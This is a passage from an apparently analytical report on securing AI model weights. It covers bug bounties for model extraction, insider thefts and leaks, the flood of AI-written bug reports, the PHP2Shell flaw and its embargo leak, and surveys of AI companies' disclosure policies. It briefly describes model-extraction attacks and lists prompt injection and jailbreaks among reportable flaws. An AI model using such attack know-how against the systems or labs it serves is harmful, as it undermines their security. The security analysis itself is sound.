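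Uncertainty about whether Google pays for partial theft may be a bigger obstacle than the price. Carlini and colleagues measured GPT-3.5's hidden size and estimated the cost of extracting its final layer, but didn't extract it. Bounty rules usually ask for this kind of restraint, yet a researcher who stopped at the same point with a Google model couldn't be sure of earning anything. The 2023 rule required the exact architecture or weights, so the safest way to qualify would have been to extract more of the model. Google could remove this incentive by stating that it pays for part of a model.

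## Leaks and spying by people with authorized access

Bug bounties pay outside researchers to find ways into a system, but insiders already have access. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken model weights. Weights leaked from Meta in 2023 and from Mistral in 2024, apparently through outsiders whom the companies had trusted with copies. A bounty would almost certainly not have prevented the leaks or the alleged recording, though the kind of research that grants fund might have helped in the Mistral case.

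### The recording device at OpenAI

The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the criminal complaint against Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Around September 30, 2026, staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. Meetings in that room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI determined that someone had installed the recorder about two days earlier and that its contents were unreadable without a key. Security cameras had shown Alfozan on several earlier dates near the room, which he was not authorized to enter. It is unclear whether staff found the recorder in a routine sweep or by chance.

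Alfozan still worked at OpenAI on October 5, when he allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), he left a bag in another room that day. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder. OpenAI had found the first device five days earlier, although some later news reports say he planted it on October 5.

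Prosecutors allege that Alfozan planned extensively and had used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. The FBI says he also used his wife's chatbot account to work out how to build a recorder (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). The questions covered speech-triggered recording, live listening through a browser and encrypting the memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to hide more devices around the building. The complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings, according to an Associated Press report published by BNN Bloomberg, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026).

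The charge is much narrower than the publicity suggests. Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or theft of trade secrets. A judge set the trial for January 20, 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026).

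Prosecutors and the defense disagree about whether the case involves spying for a foreign state. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia dated three days after his arrest, and the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his entire bail. But on November 24 Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," Tse said. The defense argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrongly treating the investigation as complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

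The next day prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that a judge was due to hear the request on December 3. According to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), investigators say they found dozens of recordings of meetings, many of which may contain trade secrets, along with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. The recorder in the conference room had been there for only about two days, so if the allegation is right, some of the recordings probably came from other devices or earlier occasions that OpenAI had missed.

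On October 13, OpenAI said that "at this time" it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or exfiltrated model weights, source code or customer data. Constantin's *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (2026) restates this as a claim that nobody took any weights, which OpenAI did not make. According to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026), prosecutors have since said that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. That does not show that he had access to weights. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes him as a product team engineer, a job that may not have required such access.

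The alleged target was spoken conversations, which the main defenses for model weights do not protect. A 32-gigabyte memory card can hold more than 2,000 hours of phone-quality speech.

A bug bounty could not sensibly invite strangers to search an executive floor, and Anthropic's rules exclude insiders and physical break-ins. A hired team could test this defense by hiding a harmless recorder and timing how long staff take to find it. Grants seem no more relevant, since none of the eight projects OpenAI described dealt with bugged rooms. OpenAI says its own models helped it understand the real device and trace it to an employee.

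### Weights that leaked after companies shared them

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved, under a license that barred commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download all four models. Together the models had about 117 billion weights, or roughly 235 gigabytes at two bytes each. The leaker's identity is not publicly known, but the files presumably came from an approved researcher.

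The link was public, so Meta could discover this leak without an investigation. The leak involved no software flaw that a bounty hunter could have reported. Anyone who can download a file can pass it on, and Meta surely knew that when it chose to share the weights. Meta could have kept the weights on its own servers and let researchers send questions to the models, but many researchers needed the weights themselves to examine or retrain the models.

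In late January 2024, an anonymous account uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French AI company. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model that Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

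A bounty could have paid people to report leaked copies, but users spotted this one quickly without being paid. A grant for work on secure enclaves, like one of OpenAI's, might have done more, because an enclave could have let the customer run the model without being able to read its weights. However, Nvidia's version may not have been available yet, and an enclave would not suit customers who need to change the model themselves.

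Insider protections that cover only a lab's own staff would not have prevented the Meta or Mistral leak. Both companies had sent the weights to organizations whose employees they did not manage, and their own egress limits could not have stopped further copying from there.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data-center secrets

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019, took documents rather than model weights. The documents described the chips, networks and software in the data centers where Google trains large AI models. When the FBI arrested him in March 2024, the Justice Department alleged that he had stolen more than 500 confidential files while covertly working for companies in China. A later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000.

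Ding's job gave him access to the information. According to the indictment, he avoided immediate detection by copying text from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs, and uploading them to a personal Google Cloud account. The uploads continued for about a year from May 2022. Meanwhile, he took a senior role at one Chinese startup and founded another.

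Google first confronted Ding in December 2023, after noticing that he had uploaded more files while in China. He said he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a startup's chief executive. Google searched his network history only after this, and found the earlier uploads about a year and a half after the first one. It also found camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China.

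In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Reuters reported in August that a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets had been partly overturned. Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026) mentions a former Google engineer sentenced to prison for such a theft. Neither headline nor summary names the engineer, but both descriptions fit Ding.

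A bounty would not have exposed him, because he used his permissions and ordinary software instead of breaking into anything. A grant could fund research on detecting suspicious activity by employees. But Google already had the records that revealed what he did, and it is unclear whether better software would have led anyone to look at them sooner.

### Which controls would have helped

The table gives a rough judgment of six controls. For the OpenAI case, it assumes that the allegations are true.

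| Control | OpenAI recorder | LLaMA leak | Mistral leak | Ding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | A locked room might have helped | Yes, if Meta had kept the weights | Yes, if Mistral had kept the weights | Partly, if he had access to files he did not need |
| Two-person approval | Only for entering the room | No, since Meta had approved the recipients | No, since Mistral had approved the customer | Perhaps for the most sensitive files |
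| Logging | Helped identify a suspect | Could list recipients but not catch the leaker | Same as for LLaMA | Revealed the earlier uploads, but late |
| Device searches | Possibly | No | No | No, since he used the network |
| Watermarks | No | Might have identified the recipient | Mistral had used one | Unlikely, since he copied out the text |
| Staff reporting channels | Possibly, if a colleague noticed something | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly, if the colleague with his badge had spoken up |

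Two-person approval does badly in these four cases because it protects a particular action, such as opening the file that holds the weights, and nobody in them is known to have done this on a lab's own servers without permission. It may still be valuable, since people tend not to attempt a theft that it would obviously block.

A company watermarks weights by making tiny changes to the numbers, so that each customer gets a slightly different copy that works equally well. If a copy leaks, the company compares it with its records to identify the customer who had it. The mark cannot stop the leak, and by itself it doesn't identify the person who uploaded the file. Two customers could also find the differences by comparing their copies, and further training may make the mark harder to detect. Mensch said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, but he did not say that Mistral used the watermark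 to trace it.

Searches for devices would have to be very thorough to find a recorder small enough to hide behind a television, and they would have to cover meeting rooms. RAND's ban on devices applies near the machines that store weights, and an executive conference room is usually somewhere else. Locking the room, disabling unused USB ports and inspecting the room regularly would be simpler and would not require searching everyone who enters the building.

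Logs help only if someone examines them. Google's records of Ding's uploads were of little use until it had another reason to suspect him. Software can flag large or unusual transfers, but it may miss someone who moves text in small pieces over many months, as Ding did. His colleague knew that he was away and that his badge was in use. A reporting channel gives people like this colleague a way to report what they know, if they trust it enough to use it.

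### What screening costs

Screening means checking people before they get access and monitoring what they do with it afterward. There is a reasonable case for more screening. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, told Marketplace that AI companies handle technology key to defense without the security and oversight expected of defense contractors. But checks before hiring would have had limited value in these cases. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before the uploads began. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors quote a message from a Saudi royal, "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!", sent ten months after Alfozan joined.

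Screening a whole company also produces many false alarms because very few employees are thieves, and any check for something this rare has the same problem. As an invented example, suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom would steal secrets. A check that flags 80 percent of thieves and 2 percent of everyone else would catch four thieves, miss one, and flag about 100 innocent people. About 96 percent of the people flagged would be innocent. If the lab checked only the 50 people who can copy weights, it would expect about one false alarm.

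**Research speed.** If 200 researchers each wait 15 minutes for approval twice a day, the lab loses 100 hours of work daily, about as much as 12 full-time employees provide. A narrow interface to the weights avoids most of this delay because few people then need approval. It is harder to protect ideas without slowing research. A researcher who can't hear about a colleague's failed experiment may spend a month repeating it, and nobody will record that month as time lost to security.

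Detecting insiders can intrude on employees' privacy, since a company may read work messages, track badge use and study what employees ask its AI tools. The evidence in the OpenAI case includes camera footage, questions to a productivity tool and the contents of a bag. Collecting some of this seems hard to object to, since security staff had just found a hidden recorder. Routine monitoring of all employees seems easier to object to, because it also collects details of their health, families and politics. A lab can reduce the harm by limiting monitoring to company systems, deleting old records and requiring a specific reason before anyone reads an individual's messages.

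**Foreign-born staff.** Defense contractors rely on government security clearances, which are generally open only to US citizens. A frontier lab that required citizenship would lose many of its best researchers, some of them to foreign competitors. US law also forbids most employers to reject people because of their national origin. Treating origin as a warning sign has dangers too. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a program against economic espionage, after critics argued that it had encouraged suspicion of scientists of Chinese descent and several prosecutions of academics had collapsed.

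Foreign governments pressure their citizens abroad, sometimes through relatives at home, so a lab can't responsibly ignore foreign ties. But a rule based on nationality would miss a citizen of the lab's own country who needs money, and it would not have covered the people who leaked the weights of LLaMA and the Mistral model. It would also make honest foreign employees less willing to report an approach by an intelligence service, because they might lose their access. It makes more sense to apply the same restrictions to everyone in a sensitive role, ask all of them about outside jobs and foreign government contacts, and offer help to anyone who comes under pressure.

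An employee gathering documents to report a safety concern to a regulator can look much like one gathering them for a competitor, because both open files outside their usual work, make copies and contact outsiders. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said the document was a brainstorming paper on safety that he had sent to outside researchers for comments. He also said OpenAI had earlier warned him for sending board members a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

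The dispute is hard to judge from outside, but it shows why an insider program can discourage the reports that a lab most needs, including reports about weak protection of weights. California's SB 53 addresses part of the problem by protecting certain employees who report serious risks and requiring large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees still have good reason to stay quiet if the security team can see who used the channel, or if it can, without anyone else's approval, open a leak investigation into someone who has just filed a complaint. A lab could keep the channel's records out of that team's reach and require a lawyer or board member outside the team to approve any such investigation.

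## AI-written reports and the strain on bounty programs

A bounty helps a company only if someone has time to check the reports. AI tools have made reports very easy to write but not nearly as easy to check. In 2026 the curl project ended its bounty and Google paused part of another because invalid reports were taking up too much of reviewers' time. AI-assisted researchers also found two of the year's most serious software flaws, in the programming language PHP, so a program that refused all AI-assisted reports would miss some of the best ones. An AI lab risks leaving a rare report about the security of its weights waiting behind thousands of worthless ones.

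### Google's pause

Google launched its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program in August 2022. The program pays $100 to $31,337 for flaws in Google's open-source software, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in the software itself. It said automated reports had increased sharply and "the vast majority" of them were invalid. Google does not appear to have published the number of reports.

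Google still accepts supply-chain reports, which cover weaknesses that let someone tamper with the software before users receive it, such as badly configured code repositories. It will also process reports that arrived before October 1. Some flaws that affect Google Cloud products may still qualify for the cloud bounty (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Flaws in open-source projects closely tied to Google's AI products go to the AI bounty, which also covers model theft. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but did not commit to reopening the program then.

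The affected projects include the programming language Go and Protocol Buffers, a format that programs use to exchange data. AI labs probably run some of this software, so the pause removes one incentive to find flaws that a thief could use against them.

Google had warned of the problem in March, when it described a "massive surge in AI-generated reports". Some reports described made-up ways to trigger a flaw, according to Keverenge. Others described real mistakes, but in code that never runs or where the mistake did little harm. Google began to require stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain flaws in its lower tiers. Reproducing the flaw in OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service for open-source software, was one acceptable form of proof. The rule quoted in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) is about the quality of the proof and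 doesn't ban AI, despite the headline. The new rule evidently wasn't enough, since Google paused the program about six months later.

Valid reports cause strain too. GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, said Google was "completely overwhelmed" by flaws that AI had found inside and outside the company. It said the volume was affecting how Google handled Android fixes.

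Google has also changed what it pays for. When it cut Chrome rewards and raised Android ones in the spring, it asked for short reports containing little more than a reproducer, a file or script that triggers the flaw. It still expected to pay more in total in 2026 than in 2025, according to Paganini. When it partly reversed the Chrome cuts in October, it set a $4,000 reward for controlled reads and crashes in some of the browser's most important processes, Gangwar reports. The $250,000 cloud reward followed in November, which Arghire describes as being for research on flaws in the system's architecture. Google now pays more for findings that take a lot of skill to demonstrate, a sensible response to tools that make simple mistakes easy to spot.

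### Curl's decision

Curl started its bounty with HackerOne in April 2019 and ended it on January 31, 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) calls the closure "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, says the bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. The share of reports that turned out to be real fell from over 15 percent to under 5 percent in 2025.

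Stenberg had tried milder measures first, according to the Linux news site LWN. He put a question about AI use on the report form, but after the first few reports, people no longer answered it honestly. He banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree.

In an interview quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he said he also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes.

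Curl still accepts reports without paying for them. Anyone can read its code, and companies that depend on it have their own reasons to scan it. An AI lab would lose more by not paying, because its servers are closed and few skilled outsiders would spend weeks testing them for free.

### What it costs to check a report

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company receives 1,000 reports a year. An engineer who costs $100 an hour spends an hour checking each, and 50 are valid. Checking costs $100,000, or $2,000 per valid report. AI tools then raise the number of reports to 5,000, of which 100 are valid. Checking now costs $500,000, or $5,000 per valid report, although the company learns of twice as many real flaws.

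The additional reports look worse on their own, because the company spent $400,000 checking 4,000 of them and found 50 more flaws, at $8,000 each. That price is well worth paying for a flaw that exposes the keys to a weight server, but not for a trivial one. The checking also takes the equivalent of nearly three full-time engineers, whom a company can hire but a volunteer project usually can't.

A false report probably takes as long to check as a real one. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that his team spends as long ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce as confirming a real bug. Between July 1 and mid-October, the PHP team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or not reproducible, about seven for each CVE. The team still had a backlog.

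Sending a report costs much less than checking one. Suppose a report takes $1 of AI use to produce, has a 1 percent chance of earning $500, and costs the company $100 to check. The sender makes an average profit of $4 per report, so a sender who cares only about money has a reason to keep sending reports that are almost always wrong.

### The PHP flaws and the leak

AI-assisted research also finds flaws worth far more than the cost of checking reports. In October 2026, Google paid $250,000 to the security company XBOW, whose researchers had used an OpenAI model to build a complete attack on Chrome in six days, according to *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026).

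The PHP flaws affected many more organizations because, by some estimates, more than 70 percent of websites use PHP. On October 21 the PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

The more serious flaw involved PHP's limit on how much memory each web request may use. When a request reached the limit, PHP stopped partway through its current step, sometimes leaving half-built data in memory that it could then treat as complete. An attacker could choose when this happened by sending a carefully constructed upload. The fix lets PHP finish its current step before stopping the request.

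A PHP developer had seen the first signs of this flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem identified by an outside audit. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the security team thought an attack was possible in theory but found no concrete way to carry it out. Every proposed fix had serious drawbacks, and the team couldn't agree on one. The foundation, which funds much of the work on PHP, calls the delay "a structural failure".

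On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program for open-source software. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported that an attacker could use a flaw in PHP to run code. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and the security company Wiz reported more ways to exploit it on August 24. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos had apparently not revealed the danger. The PHP Foundation then made the fix its top priority, but the problem was so deep in PHP that the fix changed 390 files.

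PHP gave the patch to software distributors in advance, under an embargo (an agreement to keep quiet until a set time). They all planned to publish on Thursday, October 22, but word got out two days early, through several people:

- A post appeared on the forum Hacker News and came down again, but screenshots spread. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a user admitted to breaking the embargo by accident and said they hadn't known about it.
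- Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The foundation said the video sped up other people's attempts to build one, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.
- The security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real.
- Early on October 21, the software supplier Chainguard released packages containing the fix, several hours before everyone else could get it.

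The foundation objected to Chainguard's release because attackers could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified protecting customers early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, disputes those reports, and the foundation found no working attack among those circulating on October 20. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17, before the public leak. If that is right, secrecy had already partly failed, though the attempts may not have succeeded.

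PHP could not release the fix as soon as the news leaked, because developers were still packaging it, but it moved the release forward by one day. Until then, website owners had to rely on rumors. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, found that the rumors were right about the severity and wrong about most of the details. The most widely repeated advice was to turn off a setting that affected only the other flaw, so an owner who followed it could easily have felt safe while still exposed. The official advisory's first suggestion was to remove the memory limit, which sounds risky, and Daubois saw it in none of the write-ups he read.

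Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. Greig reports that Cloudflare saw attempted attacks, and Arghire reports that mass activity began soon after the patches came out. These reports don't settle the question, because attempts can fail and the shutdowns and quick patching may have prevented many break-ins. The risk also continued after the release. An analysis cited by Greig found that 758,000 of the 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP used versions too old to receive the fix.

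A lab can fix a flaw in its own website without telling anyone, but when the flaw is in shared software like PHP, the lab depends on many other people to keep it quiet. The lab's bounty program might not help in the critical week either. Anthropic's program excludes recent public zero-days, so a researcher who found one of the company's servers still running a vulnerable version of PHP could not have counted on a reward.

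### The remedies, and who they shut out

Programs have several ways to reduce the number of bad reports, but each one also turns away some people with good ones.

| Remedy | How it works | Who it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Working proof | The reporter must demonstrate the attack | People who see a real weakness but can't build the attack or aren't allowed to run it |
| Reputation limits | Only people with a good record may submit freely | Newcomers, including an expert with one important finding |
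| Deposits | The reporter pays a fee and gets it back if the report is valid | People with little money or no easy way to pay from abroad |
| Automated triage | Software tests and ranks reports before staff read them | People whose findings look unlike earlier ones |
| Invited researchers | The company chooses who may take part | Strangers who come across a flaw by chance |
| Lower pay for easy finds | Simple flaws earn little or nothing | Beginners and people who live on small rewards |

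Anthropic requires a working proof of concept and may close reports from AI or automated scanners as "Not Applicable" if they are false or purely theoretical. This policy does not forbid using AI. PHP likewise welcomes AI-written reports from people who have reproduced the problem and understand what they are sending.

Requiring proof is probably the fairest remedy because programs then judge the report rather than the person who sent it. But it would have excluded PHP's more serious flaw in 2024, when developers suspected an attack but couldn't demonstrate one. Proof is also hard to provide for flaws that threaten model weights, since researchers must stop before they reach anything confidential under bounty rules. Someone also has to run each proof, and an AI can write one that looks convincing but fails.

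Platforms such as HackerOne keep a reputation score for each researcher and lower it when a report is marked "Not Applicable". A minimum score would have helped curl more than its bans did, because a banned user can open a new account, but that account would have no record and so wouldn't meet the minimum. A company that sets a minimum can soften the effect on newcomers by allowing each a few trial reports.

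Requiring a small deposit with each report can strongly deter people who send reports in bulk. In the earlier example, a $10 deposit would turn an average profit of $4 per report into a loss of about $6. A careful researcher who is right half the time would lose an average of $5 in deposits per report, against $250 in expected rewards. But the company decides which reports are valid and keeps the deposit when it rejects one, so researchers would need a way to appeal. It would also be unfair to keep the deposit of someone who reported a real flaw a day after someone else did.

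Google uses its Gemini models to find, sort and patch flaws in Chrome, according to its *Stronger with every update* (2026). The PHP team uses OpenAI's Daybreak Red to follow a reporter's proof through the code and group reports with the same cause, but a person still decides every case.

Letting software screen reports without human review can save a lot of money, but it can also lead to serious mistakes. Suppose the software discards 4,000 of the 5,000 reports in the example, including ten valid ones. Staff then spend $100,000 to confirm the other 90 flaws, or about $1,100 each. The company has saved $400,000 and missed ten flaws, or $40,000 per missed flaw. That's a good trade if all ten are minor, but a terrible one if any of them would give an attacker access to the weights.

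In July 2026, after a flood of AI-generated reports, GitHub split its bounty into a public program and a private one for invited researchers (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction two months earlier, when it opened its bounty to the public. Running both kinds of program lets strangers keep reporting flaws while trusted researchers get faster attention.

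Bounty programs can pay less for bugs that are easy to find, as Google did for Chrome. Google later reversed part of this change, which suggests that it had cut some rewards too far. Lower pay discourages people who send reports in bulk only if it falls below their costs, which may be a dollar or less per report. Much smaller cuts discourage people who do the work by hand.

### A report about weights in a crowded queue

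Submissions to Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's bounties, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said how many reports are waiting in its queue.

If a lab has 500 reports waiting and one engineer who checks eight each working day, in order, a new report waits about three months. A thief who found the same flaw and reached the weights could copy a terabyte in less than two weeks, even at 1 megabyte a second. Anthropic's promise to acknowledge reports within three business days doesn't shorten that wait, because an acknowledgment only confirms that the report arrived.

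The lab would do better to rank reports by the system involved than by the severity reporters claim, which it can't safely rely on. Stenberg found that reporters label every report critical because they hope for a large reward. The lab's engineers know which machines store weights, which hold encryption keys, and which are allowed to connect to either. Software could send any report that names one of these machines to a person the same day. The lab would have to keep the list private, or bulk senders would put the names in every report.

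A lab could also place a file containing a random code on each sensitive machine and promise to review immediately any report that includes a correct code. Software can check a code in a second, and an AI can't invent a valid one. The researcher would have to open one harmless file, so a lab with rules as strict as Anthropic's would need to allow that explicitly. Most rules require researchers to stop at the public website, where they wouldn't find a code, so the lab would still need to rank reports by the system they affect.

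If a lab becomes so overwhelmed that it has to pause its bounty, it can still leave the most important category open, as Google did with the supply chain for its open-source software. For a lab, that category should include any system from which someone could reach the weights.

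## Evidence from company surveys and studies of bounty costs

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Wider surveys show that more than a third of AI companies have no public way to receive reports of flaws. They also show that most companies that promised the White House they would protect model weights had published no evidence of doing so by the end of 2024. A study of Google's own bounty suggests that higher rewards bring in more of the most valuable reports. None of this research measures how many thefts a bounty prevents.

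### How many AI companies accept reports

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting policies of 264 AI companies. They chose the companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists for nine AI categories. This excluded businesses that merely use "AI" in their marketing, but it probably also excluded many small companies. They looked for each company's policy on the main bounty platforms, in search engines, on the company's website and in security.txt, a standard file that lists a site's security contact.

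| What the company offered | Share of the 264 |
|---|---|
| A bounty | 40% |
| A disclosure policy without payment | 16% |
| Only an email address or similar contact | 8% |
| No public channel | 36% |

About a quarter of the companies without a channel published some information about their security, and they may rely on their own staff or hired testers. The survey also couldn't count private bounties that companies never mention in public.

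To find out how companies treat AI flaws, Piao and colleagues extracted all 422 passages about AI from the policies and sorted them by theme. As a check, two of the researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages. Their agreement was high, at 0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Only 48 companies, or 18 percent, mentioned AI flaws. The companies that make models have the most valuable weights, and they did much better than the rest. Of these, 48 percent mentioned AI flaws and only 8 percent had no channel. Among companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms, 68 percent had no channel.

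A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no AI rules in its policy but fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. Still, when a policy doesn't mention AI, researchers can't be sure it covers AI flaws, and they often lack legal protection. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67 percent included a safe harbor, compared with 18 percent of the others.

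### Model extraction in company policies

Piao and colleagues counted 140 mentions of particular kinds of AI flaw and recorded whether the policy accepted or excluded each one.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

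The paper reports that model extraction was in scope in 90 percent of the mentions of it. That figure rests on only ten mentions, so one company deciding the other way would have lowered it to 80 percent. It also excludes companies that never mentioned model extraction. At most nine of the 264 companies, or 3.4 percent, explicitly invited reports of it.

Listing an attack as in scope doesn't guarantee a reward for reporting it. The survey records a plain yes for Google on accepting model extraction, but the offer was narrow because Google's 2023 rule required the exact architecture or weights.

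Companies were slow to make these offers. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection, which Asana, a maker of office software, added to its policy in 2020, about a year after academics studied a similar attack.

Piao and colleagues could compare rewards at only 33 programs that published what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale for AI flaws as for ordinary ones. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No program's top AI reward exceeded its top reward for an ordinary flaw. The comparison groups all AI flaws together, so it doesn't show how other companies' rewards for model theft compare with Google's $5,000.

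The survey's data end in August 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their programs since. At the time, OpenAI was one of eight companies that sent reports of AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel. It now pays for some of these reports through its Safety Bug Bounty.

### Scores on the White House promises

To find out what companies had done to protect their own weights, Wang and colleagues scored the 16 that signed the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for each indicator that its own documents, published by December 31, 2024, showed it had met. Two of the researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their coauthors.

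The overall average is 54 percent in the published version, up from 52 percent in an earlier draft. OpenAI ranked first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent.

The results for weight security were far worse. Three indicators covered this promise, and Wang and colleagues list which companies met each.

| Indicator | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|
| Stores and works with weights in a secure environment | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
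| Has a program to detect insider threats | Anthropic |
| Limits access to people whose jobs require it | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

The companies earned eight of a possible 48 points, or 17 percent, and eleven of them scored zero. The body of the published paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, which must be a mistake. That average would require 11 points in total. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two each, so Amazon and Google would need five between them, but they could have earned at most four because no company earned all three points.

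The average somewhat understates how well the industry did, because several of the companies that scored zero had few secret weights to protect. Wang and colleagues point out that the promise made little sense for companies that largely don't develop models. Meta, which also scored zero, had published the weights of its main models. The five companies that scored above zero averaged 53 percent.

A score of zero also means only that a company published no evidence. Google got no point for detecting insiders, although it had confronted Linwei Ding in December 2023 after noticing his uploads, so it evidently had some means of detection, even if a slow one. Anthropic got no point for limiting access, but less than five months after the cutoff it described its two-person approval in detail. It may well have been using some of those controls before it wrote about them.

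Companies have a fair reason not to describe their defenses, since the details can help a thief plan around them. Wang and colleagues accept this but note that at least one company met every indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk. That seems right for the indicators they used. A company can say it has an insider program without explaining what would trigger an alarm. The scores can also overstate a company's security, because a company earned its point by describing a control, whether or not the control would stop anyone.

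Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for scoring low on the promise to reward outside reports, because a bounty can't attract people who haven't heard of it. Companies still averaged only 34.4 percent on that promise, and eight scored zero. Salesforce, for example, had a bug bounty but didn't specify that it covered AI systems.

However, the scoring was stricter than the promise. One indicator covered setting up bounties, contests or prizes, and the other covered adding AI systems to an existing bounty, but under the White House text a company only has to do one of these. Adobe scored only half for adding its AI image generator to its existing bounty, which appears to satisfy the promise in full. Eight companies did at least one of the two, so about half of the signatories kept the promise as worded.

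Newer ratings don't show whether weight security has improved. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the July 2026 grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments as their models grew more powerful. The grades cover safety as a whole, so a company could lose marks for breaking a promise about testing even if it guarded its weights better than before. Anyone who repeated the White House scoring today would have more published information to use, because SB 53 now requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights.

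### Test reports and a shared reporting form

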